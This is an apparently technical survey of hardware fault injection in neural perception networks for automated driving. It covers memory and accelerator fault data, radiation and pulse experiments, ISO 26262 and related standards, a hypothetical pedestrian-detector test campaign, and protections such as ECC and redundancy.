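They report that selective protection is 12.8 times as cost-effective as keeping three copies. Ordinary ECC everywhere is about ten times as cost-effective as three copies, so choosing where to apply ECC improves the ratio by only about a quarter. Compared with ECC everywhere, selective protection saves 4.9 percentage points of chip area but raises the share of uncovered critical faults from 4.9% to 11.5%, which may be a poor trade for a safety-critical system. The area figures are estimates based on industry studies, not measurements of a finished chip.

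The 88.5% coverage may also be an overestimate. Exactly 88.5% of the critical faults that RIFT found were in attention and normalisation layers. If Khalil and colleagues protected those layers and then calculated coverage from the same faults, they did not test the protection on new faults.

These results also do not show how a perception network would respond. On average, 5.4 flips reduced the language models' accuracy to 0.25%. Guessing on questions with four options would score about 25%, so the damaged models had probably stopped giving usable answers. Language models also generate text piece by piece. Huang, Di and Li (2026), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, explain that one wrong piece becomes part of the input for the next, so a brief error can spread through the rest of the answer. A detector that processes each image separately does not carry its errors forward. Khalil and colleagues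 list vision models as future work.

### Measuring damage to object detectors

A classifier gives one answer per image, but an object detector can find some objects, miss others and report objects that aren't there. Researchers usually score detectors by average precision. A program sorts the detected boxes from all images by confidence and works down the list. After each box, it calculates precision, the share of boxes so far that are correct, and recall, the share of real objects found so far. Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall, calculated for each class and averaged over the classes.

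Suppose a detector correctly finds one car in each of 100 images, always with a confidence of 0.8. A fault then adds 100 false boxes to one image. If their confidence is 0.99, they rank above the correct boxes and average precision falls from 100% to 50%. If their confidence is 0.1, they rank below the correct boxes and average precision stays at 100%. If the fault instead makes the detector miss the car in one image, average precision falls only to 99%.

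*Hardware faults that matter* found both kinds of distortion in random fault injection. With one flipped weight bit per image, the average precision of YOLOv3 on road scenes fell from 89.4% to 34.4%, although only about 3% of the images had corrupted results. Those images contained many false boxes with high confidence. The average precision of another detector, Faster R-CNN, fell by less than one percentage point. But in road images that a weight fault corrupted, it missed almost 30% of the objects it found without the fault.

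The study therefore proposed measuring the share of images in which a fault changes the number of false or missed objects. Between 1.5% and 4.2% of weight faults had such an effect, compared with 0.4% to 1.8% of activation faults. The study measured severity separately. In YOLOv3, a harmful weight fault on road scenes from the KITTI dataset added 59 false boxes on average, covering 81% of the image, which would leave almost no free road for a planner that relied on them.

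*LFA* (2026), which trains a second network to recognise when a detector is making mistakes, avoids average precision for a similar reason. Averaging over classes can hide individual missed objects, so *LFA* labels an image as an error if the detector misses even one object.

In the 2025 study by Ruospo and colleagues, the results also depended on the test image. A picture of several overlapping horses led to far more unsafe faults than the other six images, and in one case the faulty detector reported a single sheep. The researchers warn that engineers must analyse each network separately and that even updating its weights could change the results.

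### Why lost accuracy is a weak guide to hazard

Average accuracy gives every mistake the same weight. One fault might make a detector miss every pedestrian in night scenes, which make up 1% of the test images, while another makes it label vans as lorries in 20% of the images. A search for the largest loss of accuracy would rank the second fault higher, although a car would usually brake for either vehicle. Counting corrupted images has the same weakness, since missing a parked car on the far side of the road counts as much as missing a pedestrian in front of the car.

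Accuracy also doesn't measure when mistakes occur. A detector that misses a car in 90 of 900 frames is wrong 10% of the time. A tracker can fill the gaps if the detector misses every tenth frame, but at 30 frames per second, 90 misses in a row leave the car ahead undetected for three seconds. A vehicle moving at 20 metres per second travels 60 metres in that time.

*Hardware faults that matter* examined persistent detection errors using a 126-frame video and 1,000 permanent faults in YOLOv3. It counted a false object as persistent if a simple tracker found it in at least 10 of 15 frames, or roughly half a second. After adjusting for untested bits, the study estimated that 3% of weight faults and 1.8% of activation faults caused persistent false objects. Persistent misses were much rarer. The tracked results are closer to what a planner would receive, but the experiment included no planner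 or moving car.

Many detection scores also don't account for the distance to the object. They count a box as correct if its overlap with the real object's box is at least half, measured as the shared area divided by the area the two boxes cover together. A box could pass this test even if the distance calculated from it were badly wrong, and an error of two metres is much more dangerous at a gap of 10 metres than at 80. BinFI's steering thresholds have a similar problem, because an error of five degrees counts the same in a car park and on a motorway.

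The rest of the driving system can also mask or correct the error, as it largely did for most of the faults that Hegde and colleagues selected on still images. A search that rewards total collapse may also favour faults that a safety check would catch. In OpenPilot, Schmedding and colleagues saw far fewer planner alerts with faults in the highest-ranked weights than with random faults, although these faults caused more hazards than the random ones.

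Testing a network alone is still useful for narrowing a huge fault space before simulation, especially if the score closely reflects what the car will do. STAFI scores faults by how much they change the predicted path, and most of the faults it found this way had the intended effect in closed loop. Average accuracy is a riskier score because a fault that makes the network miss only a few pedestrians may barely change it, and the search would then discard that fault before simulation could reveal the danger.

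## Whether the faults found occur in real hardware

A search that flips exponent bits will find dangerous exponent flips even if such flips never occur in real chips. To judge how much its results matter, engineers need to know how often real hardware fails, and how. The best evidence comes from server memory in daily use, chips exposed to particle beams or electromagnetic pulses, and driving software run on real computers. None of this evidence comes from counting faults in cars on the road.

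### Memory faults in the field

Engineers measure fault rates in FIT, the number of failures in a billion hours of operation. *Corrigendum to: A Systematic Study of DDR4 DRAM Faults in the Field* (Beigi, Cao and colleagues, 2024) reports corrected rates for server memory from two vendors, 72 FIT per memory chip for one and 96 for the other. About 77% of the faults affected a single bit. The rest affected several bits, such as part of a row, a column or a whole bank of the chip. Only 39% of one vendor's faults and 28% of the other's were probably transient, and the rest were intermittent or permanent.

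Few of these faults resemble the pairs of bit flips that Schmedding and colleagues injected into single weights. The closest match is a fault confined to one memory word, which made up 1.4% of one vendor's faults and almost none of the other's. STAFI's pairs of flips in separate weights would usually require two faults, or one large fault that also corrupts many other bits.

With the common type of ECC, Beigi and colleagues put the rate of faults that cause uncorrectable errors at 17 and 23 FIT per chip. These figures equal the rates of all multi-bit faults, so the researchers evidently counted every multi-bit fault as uncorrectable. This may overstate the rate. *Cerberus* (2026), a paper on memory protection, points out that a column fault typically flips only one bit per access, which ECC can repair. Beigi and colleagues found no uncorrectable faults with Chipkill, a stronger code that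 can repair the failure of a whole memory chip. An earlier field study, described in *Large Scale Studies of Memory, Storage, and Network Failures* (2019), found that Chipkill reduced errors 42-fold compared with the common code.

Average rates don't show how much machines differ. Over fourteen months at Facebook, 1% of the servers with correctable memory errors produced 97.8% of those errors, according to *Errors in Flash-Memory-Based Solid-State Drives* (2017). One lasting fault can cause an error every time the computer reads the damaged cells. Server rates are also only a rough guide to rates in cars, which use other types of memory and expose them to more heat and vibration.

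### Perception networks in a neutron beam

Faults in a processor's logic are harder to observe than memory faults, so researchers make them more frequent with a beam of neutrons like those that cosmic rays produce in the atmosphere. Fernandes dos Santos, Kritikakou and colleagues used beams about a billion times as intense as the natural neutron flux at sea level in *Characterizing a Neutron-Induced Fault Model for Deep Neural Networks* (2022). They ran the object detectors YOLO and Faster R-CNN and the image classifier ResNet on two types of NVIDIA GPU, and studied errors in the processor rather than in main memory.

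Up to 61% of the wrong outputs were critical, meaning they changed a detection or a classification. ECC reduced total errors about tenfold but did not reduce the critical ones, which came from parts of the GPU that ECC does not cover.

Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues then tried to reproduce the beam results in software. YOLOv3's misdetection rate in the beam was 8.66 times what single bit flips predicted. Simulating more complex faults, such as replacing the results of 32 parallel threads with zeros or random values, gave predictions much closer to the beam results. A GPU runs threads in groups of 32, called warps, and a fault in the circuit that schedules a warp can corrupt all 32 results. The software tests used only video frames that had already led to critical errors in the beam, so the agreement may be weaker on ordinary frames.

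The choice of test images also affects how many critical errors occur. *Reliability Assessment of Deep Neural Networks and Accelerators Across Design Stages* (Ahmadilivani, Cherezova and colleagues, 2026) reports neutron-beam tests of two image classifiers with ECC switched on. Images that the networks classified correctly but with low confidence led to 7.79 times as many critical errors as randomly chosen images. A campaign on random, mostly easy images could therefore underestimate the danger of a fault on a dark or cluttered road. However, high-confidence images also led to 2.19 times as many critical errors as random ones, which confidence cannot explain. Each group contained only 32 images, so some of these differences may be due to chance. The pattern was clearer in the paper's software simulations, which covered far more images. About 51% of faults were critical for the images classified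 with the least confidence, compared with 1.5% for those classified with the most.

### One fault, many wrong values

*FIdelity* (He, Balaprakash and Li, 2020) explains why single flips are a poor model of faults in a processor. It traced the effects of changing one flip-flop's value for one clock cycle in NVDLA, NVIDIA's open-source AI accelerator. The accelerator reuses each input and weight in many multiplications, so the damage depends on where the flip occurs.

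| What the flipped bit belongs to | Share of flip-flops | Effect on the layer's output |
|---|---|---|
| An input or weight on its way to on-chip memory | 7.3% | Every output that uses the value is wrong |
| An input or weight near the multipliers | 37.8% | Up to 16 outputs are wrong |
| A partial sum or finished output | 37.9% | One output is wrong |
| Local control | 5.7% | One output takes an unpredictable value |
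| Global control | 11.3% | Many or all outputs are wrong, or the program stalls |

A flipped weight in main memory corrupts every output that uses that weight. Only the flip-flops that carry weights towards on-chip memory, 4.8% of the total, have this effect. A global control fault can give the accelerator the wrong layer size or memory address, and changing a single weight cannot reproduce that. He et al. checked their fault models against 60,000 faults in a detailed circuit simulation. They found that injecting single bit flips into the values visible to software underestimated the failure rate by a factor of up to 25.

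In the comparison by Tonetto and colleagues, software injection instead overstated the harm. Both results are plausible because software injection omits the masking inside circuits, which makes the hardware look worse than it is, and also omits shared values and control logic, which makes it look better. Even detailed models can give different results. For one small matrix-multiplication unit, Ahmadilivani and colleagues estimated the chance that a fault reaches the output at 64% by logic simulation and 5% by emulation on reconfigurable chips, though the two models had different numbers of storage cells.

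Permanent faults produce yet another pattern. Tung, Huang and colleagues simulated them in *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) by fixing individual signals at 0 or 1 in a gate-level model of an NVIDIA data-centre GPU. They ran 63 small test programs, using more than three million hours of simulator time. About half of the corrupted values became zero. Fewer than 40% of the values with flipped bits had only one flip. Control faults often corrupted between 20% and 75% of the output of one of the GPU's processor blocks.

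Exponent bits were the least affected, because the circuits that calculate exponents are simpler. This is a problem for searches that concentrate on exponent flips, at least when they are meant to represent arithmetic faults. The problem doesn't apply to stored weights, where an exponent bit is as exposed to faults as any other. Tung and colleagues tested simple sums and matrix multiplications, so they did not measure how a detector would respond.

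### Wrong answers without an alarm

Some physical faults produce long runs of wrong answers, much as flipped weights do in simulations. In *Proton Irradiation Characterization of an Open-Source ML Accelerator on a Zynq UltraScale+*, Memon, Graczyk and colleagues (2026) fired protons at a circuit board that was repeatedly classifying the same ten images. The board's main memory had no ECC. In one test, the network classified 61 images correctly and then answered "bird" 39 times in a row, although none of the ten images showed a bird.

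The wrong answers arrived at the normal pace, one every 23 or 24 milliseconds, so the fault lasted at least 0.9 seconds. A car moving at 20 metres per second would travel 18 metres in that time. The system log and power readings looked normal, as did a test of 0.5% of the memory. As far as anyone observed, the errors ended when the program reloaded the accelerator on schedule.

Memon and colleagues recorded one other case of wrong answers and seven interruptions that stopped the program. All nine events occurred while the beam covered both the processor and the memory. But the researchers used this wider beam only after the narrower one, when the board had already absorbed more radiation, so the results do not prove that memory faults were the cause.

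*Shooting Neutrons at Neurons* (2026) also reports sudden failures. It tested a spiking network, whose artificial neurons communicate by pulses, on recognising handwritten digits. Accuracy fell abruptly in two of six four-hour runs, and the paper suggests that the cause may be something other than the memory faults it simulated.

*Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2* (Kučerák, Breier and Hou, May 2026) reports similar failures from electromagnetic pulses. The stick is a small USB accelerator for vision networks. A coil near its chip produced a pulse lasting 160 billionths of a second, which induced currents in the chip's wiring.

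Their experiment was also a guided fault search, run on a physical chip. There were more than a million combinations of coil position, height and voltage, so an optimiser used earlier results to choose about 16,000 trials. It found two sensitive spots about 7 millimetres apart. The researchers then fixed the settings at one spot and repeated the pulse 256 times for each network, either during classification or one second before it began.

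| Network and timing | No clear change | Slightly less accurate | Lasting collapse | Device stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, during | 57% | 0.4% | 24% | 19% |
| ResNet-50, during | 48% | 3% | 31% | 19% |
| VGG-11, during | 25% | 16% | 19% | 40% |
| ResNet-18, before | 68% | 0% | 18% | 13% |
| ResNet-50, before | 54% | 0% | 27% | 20% |
| VGG-11, before | 36% | 23% | 29% | 12% |

In 18% to 31% of trials, accuracy collapsed from above 70% to below 5% and stayed there until the researchers reloaded the network. The stick kept returning results without reporting an error. In 12 of the 22 collapses for which the researchers recorded the full output, the network gave the same answer for every image. The researchers could not tell whether the pulse had corrupted weights, instructions or configuration data.

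The experiment shows that one brief disturbance can disable a vision network until it is reloaded, so the collapses that weight searches look for are physically possible. It does not show how often they happen. Kučerák and colleagues excluded the search trials from their rates because the optimiser favoured harmful settings, and even the fixed trials used a spot chosen for its sensitivity. When they applied pulses at 2,750 random positions before classification, only three, or about 0.1%, clearly caused a lasting collapse. They tested a single stick and do not present their figures as predictions of failure rates in use.

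### Camera faults and driving software on real hardware

There is less evidence about sensor faults on real hardware. *Hardware-Aware Characterization of Edge AI Inference under LLM-Driven Fault Injection* (Pasandideh, Azarafza and Rettberg, 2026) tested three small YOLO detectors on an NVIDIA Jetson Nano, a low-power computer for robots. A language model wrote 7,950 descriptions of camera faults and bad viewing conditions, and an image generator used them to degrade pictures from a small indoor robot. The detectors kept 89% to 92% of their normal detections on average and more than 70% in the worst sets of images.

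The study used a real computer but artificial camera faults, and it doesn't compare the generated pictures with pictures from broken cameras. Its fault categories include fog and darkness, which are not faults. The detectors had no influence on the robot's movements, so the results cannot show whether the missed detections would have caused a hazard.

*FaultGene*, published in October 2026, uses hardware-in-the-loop tests, in which a workstation simulates the road and sends camera images to a Jetson computer that runs the driving software and sends back control commands. Each test needs a program that specifies the traffic, the fault, when it starts and how severe it is. Engineers normally write these programs by hand, but FaultGene uses the language model Qwen3-14B to generate them from an ordinary scenario and a description of the fault.

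The researchers used 600 combinations of scenario and fault to train the language model. The model drafted a test, the rig ran it, and a second AI model compared the video with one from a handmade test. If the drafted test failed to run, changed the scene too much or had no relevant effect on the driving, the language model received feedback and tried again. The researchers then trained it on the corrected tests so that it could write new ones in one attempt.

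They compared it with a language model that had no such training, using 200 new combinations. For a driving system with separate perception, planning and control, the share of tests that compiled and ran successfully rose from about 55% to 89%. For a network that steers directly from camera images, it rose from about 53% to 85%. The average agreement with the handmade tests, on a scale from 0 to 1, roughly doubled, from 0.45 to 0.89 for the first system and from 0.43 to 0.86 for the second.

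FaultGene's tests also reproduced the main trends of the handmade ones. When the camera lost 10% of its frames, the car overtook successfully in 62% of FaultGene's tests and 55% of the handmade ones, and followed another vehicle successfully in 92% and 94%. In both sets, bit flips did the most damage in control and the least in perception.

The published 72-fold saving is an estimate for preparation time, which falls from 12 hours to ten minutes for each type of fault. The simulated drives take as long as before, so a campaign of 1,000 drives with 20 types of fault takes 203 hours instead of 440, or 2.16 times as fast. This leaves out the work of building the handmade tests and training the model.

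An engineer chooses each fault in FaultGene, which doesn't search for critical faults itself. The study doesn't compare it with random or guided injection. FaultGene's feedback could include a request for a more severe fault when a test did too little harm, so the failure rate in its tests may overstate the danger of typical faults. The rig captures delays and other effects of a real computer, but software tools choose and flip the bits.

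### Fault rate times the chance of a hazard

To compare faults, an engineer can multiply how often each one occurs by the chance that it leads to a hazard:

risk = fault rate × P(hazard | fault)

A full assessment would also weigh how serious each hazard is. He et al. used a similar formula for NVDLA, multiplying the fault rate of a flip-flop by the number of flip-flops and the probability of a failure. They estimated a failure rate of 9.5 FIT with YOLO, counting a stalled program or a change of more than 10% in the detector's precision score as a failure. Their target for these circuits was 0.2 FIT, a share of the 10 FIT that the car safety standard allows for the whole chipset. The estimate depends on a flip-flop fault rate measured on an older generation of chips.

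The table below uses a hypothetical network with 5.8 million 32-bit weights, about the size of Supercombo, stored in memory without ECC. If a memory chip holds 8 gigabits and has 55 single-bit faults per billion hours (FIT), as one vendor's chips did, each bit's fault rate is about 6.4 × 10⁻⁹ FIT. The network fills about 2% of the chip. The memory rates in the table follow from these figures, the accelerator rate comes from He and colleagues, and the camera rate and all the hazard probabilities are invented.

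| Fault | Rate (FIT) | Chance of a hazard | Risk (FIT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top exponent bit in one of 50 weights found by a search | 0.0000003 | 90% | 0.0000003 |
| Top exponent bit in any weight | 0.037 | 10% | 0.004 |
| Memory fault that affects several bits of the network | 0.37 | 10% | 0.04 |
| Accelerator fault that spoils the detector's output | 9.5 | 1% | 0.1 |
| Loose camera connector that drops frames | 500 | 0.1% | 0.5 |

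When they occur, the exponent flips found by the search are 900 times as likely to cause a hazard as the loose connector, but the connector's overall risk is more than a million times as high. In a fleet of a million cars, each driven 300 hours a year, the connector would cause a hazard about once in seven years, and flips in the 50 exponent bits would cause one about once in 12 million years.

In this example, multi-bit memory faults are also about ten times as common as flips in all the top exponent bits combined. A search limited to single-bit flips would miss them, even though one multi-bit fault can corrupt many weights.

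### The case for searching for the worst

A search could use these rates to reward likelihood, as adaptive stress testing does. But the engineer would need a rate for each fault, and the available rates are uncertain. In the data from Beigi and colleagues, permanent faults were twice as common in one vendor's memory as in the other's. An average rate is also a poor guide to a particular car with a damaged chip, where the same cells may fail every day. If a fault is almost certain to cause a crash and its true rate might be a thousand times the estimate, it deserves attention even when its estimated risk is small.

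Rare faults occur regularly in a large fleet. Suppose each of a million cars has four memory chips with the lower rate of 72 FIT and runs for 300 hours a year. The fleet would have about 86 memory faults a year, about 21 of them affecting several bits. Most would miss the perception network or do no harm, but every car with the same software has the same weak spots. An attacker can also target those spots, in which case the natural fault rate is irrelevant.

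A permanent fault is more dangerous than a brief one because it is more likely to be present when the car enters a situation where the fault matters. Suppose a fault has a 0.1% chance of causing a hazard in each hour of driving. The chance of a hazard is less than one in three million if the fault lasts one second, but 63% if it goes unnoticed for 1,000 hours. Between 61% and 72% of the memory faults that Beigi and colleagues analysed were intermittent or potentially permanent, so a one-minute simulated drive can greatly understate the danger of a fault that persists for months.

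## Using the results to test and protect neural perception

To reproduce a critical fault that a search has found, engineers need a record of the network version, the flipped bit, the scene, the random seed and the moment of injection. They can then trace the error from the network to the brakes and find out why nothing masked it. They can also repeat the drive after every software change, as programmers do with known bugs.

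Known critical faults are also useful for testing a protection. *Accelerating Transient Fault Injection Campaigns by using Dynamic HDL Slicing* (2020) first identifies the faults that make an unprotected chip fail, then injects only those to measure what percentage the protection handles. This avoids running tests on faults that would not cause a failure even without protection. However, the measured percentage applies to critical faults in general only if the list of known faults is complete or a fair sample, and a list from a guided search is usually neither.

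### What the standards ask for

ISO 26262, the standard for hazards caused by malfunctioning car electronics, grades safety requirements from ASIL A (the least strict) to ASIL D (the strictest). ASIL stands for Automotive Safety Integrity Level. In Part 6, which covers software, ISO (2018) rates fault injection as follows:

| What the engineers test | ASIL A | ASIL B | ASIL C | ASIL D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
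| A single software unit | Recommended | Recommended | Recommended | Highly recommended |
| Several units working together | Recommended | Recommended | Highly recommended | Highly recommended |

These ratings are not strict obligations, because developers must apply an appropriate combination of methods from a longer list. ISO's examples of fault injection include corrupting variables and processor registers, which seems to cover flipping a bit in a stored weight. Part 6 lists methods for deriving test cases, which are analysing the requirements, grouping equivalent inputs, testing boundary values and guessing likely errors from experience. Guided search is not on the list, although a team could use the results of an earlier search as experience for guessing errors.

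UL Solutions' *What to expect with version 3 of ISO 26262* points out that ISO 26262 is limited to malfunctions. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, such as those from ordinary misperception. Bit flips therefore fall under ISO 26262. Injecting a false distance or removing an object at the detector's output can be used in testing under both standards, because an ordinary misperception could produce the same output as a hardware fault.

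In December 2024, ISO (2024) published ISO/PAS 8800, which covers AI in road vehicles. Its scope includes random hardware errors in AI elements, but it doesn't detail particular methods such as deep neural networks. In the final draft, ISO explains that the document adapts ISO 26262 for malfunctions of AI systems and extends ISO 21448 for their other weaknesses. ISO adds that detailed requirements are not possible because AI has so many uses and changes so quickly. The document has clauses on testing AI components, but none of its headings mentions fault injection or guided search.

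UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous vehicles, concerns the safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a vehicle is safe enough for a stated use. It covers fault detection and mitigation, among other topics, but sets no pass/fail criteria, according to The Robot Report's *UL publishes first autonomous vehicle drone standard*. The scope statement published by ANSI, the American standards institute, describes the requirements as "necessary, but possibly not sufficient" for an acceptable safety case.

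None of these provisions requires guided search. *RISC-V Functional Safety for Autonomous Automotive Systems* (2026), a research proposal, suggests using it for ISO 26262 campaigns, with a reinforcement-learning agent that chooses each fault. The agent's reward would be the gain in diagnostic coverage divided by the resources the injection uses. Diagnostic coverage is the share of dangerous faults that the safety mechanisms catch. In its *Automotive Standards Update* (2026), Omnex expects the third edition of ISO 26262 in the second quarter of 2028.

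### A test campaign for a pedestrian detector

Suppose a camera network detects pedestrians for a car's emergency brake. The car is travelling at 10 metres per second (36 km/h) towards a pedestrian standing in its path. It can brake at 7 metres per second squared, so it needs 7.1 metres to stop. Under the braking rule in *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2025), the brake first acts when the time to collision falls below *v*/3.8 seconds, where *v* is the speed in metres per second. At this speed the threshold is 2.6 seconds, which the car reaches 26.3 metres from the pedestrian.

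The team first defines the hazard as the car coming within its stopping distance of the pedestrian without having braked. This happens 1.9 seconds after the brake should have acted, or about 57 frames at 30 frames per second. Braking hard for a pedestrian who isn't there is a separate hazard and needs its own search, in scenes with a vehicle behind the car.

Next, the team defines the fault model. The detector has 5 million weights, stored as 8-bit integers in memory without error correction. Each fault flips one of the 40 million bits and lasts for the whole drive. The team should base this model on evidence from real hardware. Faults in the accelerator or the camera need separate fault-injection campaigns.

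The team then injects 3,000 random flips, one per simulated drive, to estimate how often a flip causes the hazard. If three do, the estimated rate is 0.1%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.02% to 0.29%. This corresponds to about 40,000 critical bits, but the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 8,000 to 117,000.

The team then runs the search on recorded footage. The search ranks the weights by gradient and flips the higher bits of the top-ranked ones. The score is the longest run of frames in which the detector misses a pedestrian in the car's path, because a tracker can bridge scattered misses. To see whether the search is worth the effort, the team also runs the same number of tests with a simple rule, such as flipping the top bit of the largest weights in the early layers.

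The team runs the 500 worst flips in closed-loop simulation and compares each drive with a golden run. If 150 of them cause the hazard, the team should still keep the other 350 for now, because they may be dangerous in another scene.

For example, one flipped weight might delay the first detection by a second. In the original scene, the car starts braking 16.3 metres from the pedestrian and stops 9.2 metres short. If the pedestrian instead steps out from behind a parked van 12 metres ahead, the car starts braking 2 metres away and hits them at 8.5 metres per second. Without the fault, it would have stopped in time. The team therefore tests all 500 flips in, say, ten scenes with different speeds, lighting and positions. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021) distinguishes fault injection from the search for dangerous scenes but notes that fault injection can also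 find them.

The next step is to group duplicates. If 120 of the 150 hazardous flips disable the same filter in the first layer, those 120 point to one weakness. The team should choose its grouping rule in advance, for example by filter and type of accident, so that it can't adjust the count afterwards.

After repairing the weaknesses, the team has to search again, because the repair changes the fault space. Error correction adds check bits that can also flip, and activation limits are stored numbers that a fault can corrupt. Retraining changes the weights, so a critical bit may become harmless or a harmless bit critical. The old faults are still useful for checking that the repair works as intended. To find out whether it also works on faults it wasn't designed for, the team should set aside some groups of faults before designing the repair and test it on those.

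Measuring the improvement takes many more drives. If 3,000 new random flips cause no hazard, the true rate could still be as high as 0.1%, which was the estimate before the repair. Showing that the rate is below 0.01% takes about 30,000 drives without a hazard, or 500 hours at one minute each. The first round takes about 142 hours for 3,000 random drives, 500 replays and 5,000 drives in varied scenes.

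### Protections and their costs

Limits on activation values, such as those Ranger sets, are among the protections that need the least computation, because they add only one comparison for each value while the car drives. But they don't restore the correct value, and they probably help less with 8-bit weights, because a bit flip in one of these often produces a wrong value within the normal range.

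Error-correcting memory can restore the original bits, and the proportion of extra memory it needs depends on the size of the protected block. To correct one flip among *k* data bits, a standard code needs *r* check bits, where 2^*r* ≥ *k* + *r* + 1. An 8-bit weight needs four check bits, or 50% extra memory, while a 256-bit block needs nine, or 3.5%. Protecting a few scattered weights individually can therefore save less memory than expected. RIFT's selective scheme likewise saved only a little chip area compared with error correction everywhere.

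Duplicated computation means running the network twice and comparing the answers. This roughly doubles the computing work. A mismatch reveals an error but doesn't show which answer is right, so a majority vote requires a third run. Each run also needs its own stored copy of the weights, because two runs that read the same flipped weight will give the same wrong answer. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) reproduces an ISO 26262 table on error handling that highly recommends independent parallel redundancy only at ASIL D. The table highly recommends graceful degradation, which keeps the most important functions running after a failure, at ASIL C and D. In the example, the car could slow down and warn the driver whenever the two answers disagree.

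A check across time compares each frame with earlier ones. It needs little computing, but it can cause delays or false alarms. If the brake waits for five frames to confirm a pedestrian, the car travels another 1.7 metres at 10 metres per second. If the software keeps tracking a pedestrian who has disappeared from view, the car may brake when nobody is there. The check also fails if a lasting fault stops the detector from ever reporting the pedestrian. A regular checksum of the stored weights could catch such a fault and trigger a reload, but at the same speed the car could travel 10 metres before a once-a-second checksum detected it.

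A second sensor can help even when the network stays wrong. In closed-loop simulations of OpenPilot, Chen, Xiao and colleagues altered the network's estimate of the distance to the car ahead by 10 to 38 metres, to imitate the effect of misleading patches on that car. Without any protection, every drive with this error ended in an accident. Emergency braking prevented 19.17% of the accidents when it used the same corrupted distance, and all of them when it used an independent source. That result is the best possible case, because the independent source was always correct, whereas a real radar can also miss a pedestrian.

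Protections can also interfere with one another. When Chen, Xiao and colleagues corrupted both distance and steering, a simulated driver alone prevented 69.17% of accidents, but the driver combined with emergency braking and a limit on control commands prevented only 50% to 51.67%. They blame the emergency brake, which overrides the driver. But their results point at least as much to the command limit, because the driver and the limit without emergency braking prevented only 38.33%, and adding the emergency brake improved that result.

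Fault-aware training exposes the network to faults while it learns, so the car needs no extra hardware. However, training takes longer, and the retrained network must be tested again. *Applying Reinforcement Learning to Protect Deep Neural Networks from Soft Errors* (2025) notes that many methods of this kind corrupt the training data instead of the weights, and so may underestimate faults inside the network.

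### Learning which bits to protect

That 2025 study uses reinforcement learning to choose which bits to protect. For each layer, the agent creates a mask with eight entries, one per bit of an 8-bit weight. An entry of 1 means the memory protects that bit in every weight of the layer. The program injects faults into the layer and measures the network's accuracy. The reward is higher when accuracy stays close to its target and lower when the mask protects more bits.

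The researchers tested a small network on handwritten digits and ResNet-18 on small colour photographs, with the weights stored in simulated memory. They compared the agent's masks with a Hamming code (a standard error-correcting code) and with protecting the most significant bits.

| Protection | Average redundancy |
|---|---|
| Agent's masks, digit network | 50.05% |
| Agent's masks, ResNet-18 | 51.25% |
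| Most significant bits | 56.24% |
| Hamming code | 75.00% |

At a bit error rate of 20%, with the agent's masks on the most sensitive layers, accuracy fell from 98.9% to 97.67% for the digit network and from 89.6% to 80.8% for ResNet-18. The study reports a gain of at least 10% to 15% over the other methods on the test network.

Training was slow, although reusing what the agent had learned on one layer cut the time from 181 hours to 101 for ResNet-18 and from 20 hours to 7.5 for the digit network. The agent's training allowed up to 100,000 steps (200 episodes of 500 steps each), but an 8-bit mask has only 256 possible values. Because the method handles one layer at a time, the researchers could have tested every mask for a layer. The study doesn't compare the agent with this exhaustive search, so it doesn't show that reinforcement learning was needed.

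The error rates are also far higher than those in field data on memory. At a realistic rate, bit flips are so rare that a code for large blocks could correct nearly all single-bit faults with about 4% extra memory. The masks may be more useful for memory that runs at very low voltage to save power, where errors are more common.

### RAPID-DNN: moving sensitive layers between chips

*RAPID-DNN* (Debnath, Guha and colleagues, 2026) divides a network's layers between two AI accelerators, Eyeriss and SIMBA, and looks for a division that loses less accuracy when faults occur. It does this without adding check bits or spare copies. The method first injects faults into one layer at a time and picks the two or three most sensitive layers. An evolutionary search then tries different assignments of layers to chips and scores each by running time, energy use and average accuracy loss under faults, with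 extra tests on the sensitive layers.

The researchers used five image classifiers and 512 images to compare it with CNNParted, which considers only time and energy. In the main test, each value exposed to faults had a 10% chance of having one bit flipped.

| Network | Accuracy with CNNParted | Accuracy with RAPID-DNN | Extra running time | Extra energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 13.54% | 17.15% | 9.65% | 9.52% |
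| SqueezeNet | 23.57% | 42.06% | 14.8% | 9.3% |
| ResNet18 | 63.98% | 79.70% | 0.72% | 1.49% |
| VGG16 | 66.07% | 72.98% | 2.27% | 2.74% |
| MobileNetV2 | 70.28% | 74.59% | −0.06% | 0.75% |

Average accuracy rose by 9.81 percentage points. The published average increases are 2.38% for running time and 3.34% for energy, but these come from totals across all five networks, and VGG16 alone accounts for three quarters of the running time. If each network counts equally, the average increases are about 5.5% for time and 4.8% for energy.

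The benefit depends heavily on the fault rate. At a 20% fault probability, ResNet18 kept an accuracy of 70.84% with RAPID-DNN and 25.38% with CNNParted. At 1%, the gain across the five networks was only 0.48 to 1.26 points. Even a 1% rate corrupts about 117,000 of ResNet18's weights when faults strike the weights, so the experiment provides little evidence about a single flipped bit.

More than three quarters of the improvement in average accuracy came from including accuracy under faults as a goal, and the rest came from measuring the sensitivity of each layer. When Debnath and colleagues treated all layers as equally sensitive, average accuracy was 55.03%, compared with 57.30% for the full method.

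It is also unclear why moving a layer to the other chip should help. The printed algorithm flips bits the same way whichever chip runs the layer, both chips use 16-bit numbers, and the paper gives no separate fault rates for them. If one chip were more reliable, it would make sense to put the sensitive layers on it. Debnath and colleagues acknowledge that they used abstract faults and estimated the hardware costs, and they plan tests on physical chips. Neither RAPID-DNN nor the bit-mask study tested an object detector or a moving car.

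### What search results can support in a safety case

The main argument for including guided search in a safety case is that a single counterexample can refute a general claim. If the case claims that no single bit flip can disable the emergency brake, one reproducible flip that does so disproves the claim within the simulation, without any statistics. In the example, the search found 150 hazardous flips in 500 closed-loop drives, while random injection needed about 1,000 drives to find each one. *RISC-V Functional Safety for Autonomous Automotive Systems* argues that fixed test strategies explore large fault spaces poorly. If the team finds hazardous flips early, it can still change the memory or add a sensor at low cost.

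The main objection is that fixing the faults found may hardly change the risk. If the team protected against only the 150 flips found, about 39,850 of the estimated 40,000 critical bits would remain, and the rate would still be about 0.1%. Protecting whole layers might remove far more, but only tests on other faults can show whether it does. Like any campaign, the search also covers only its own fault model and simulator, and a simulated pedestrian may be easier to detect than a real one.

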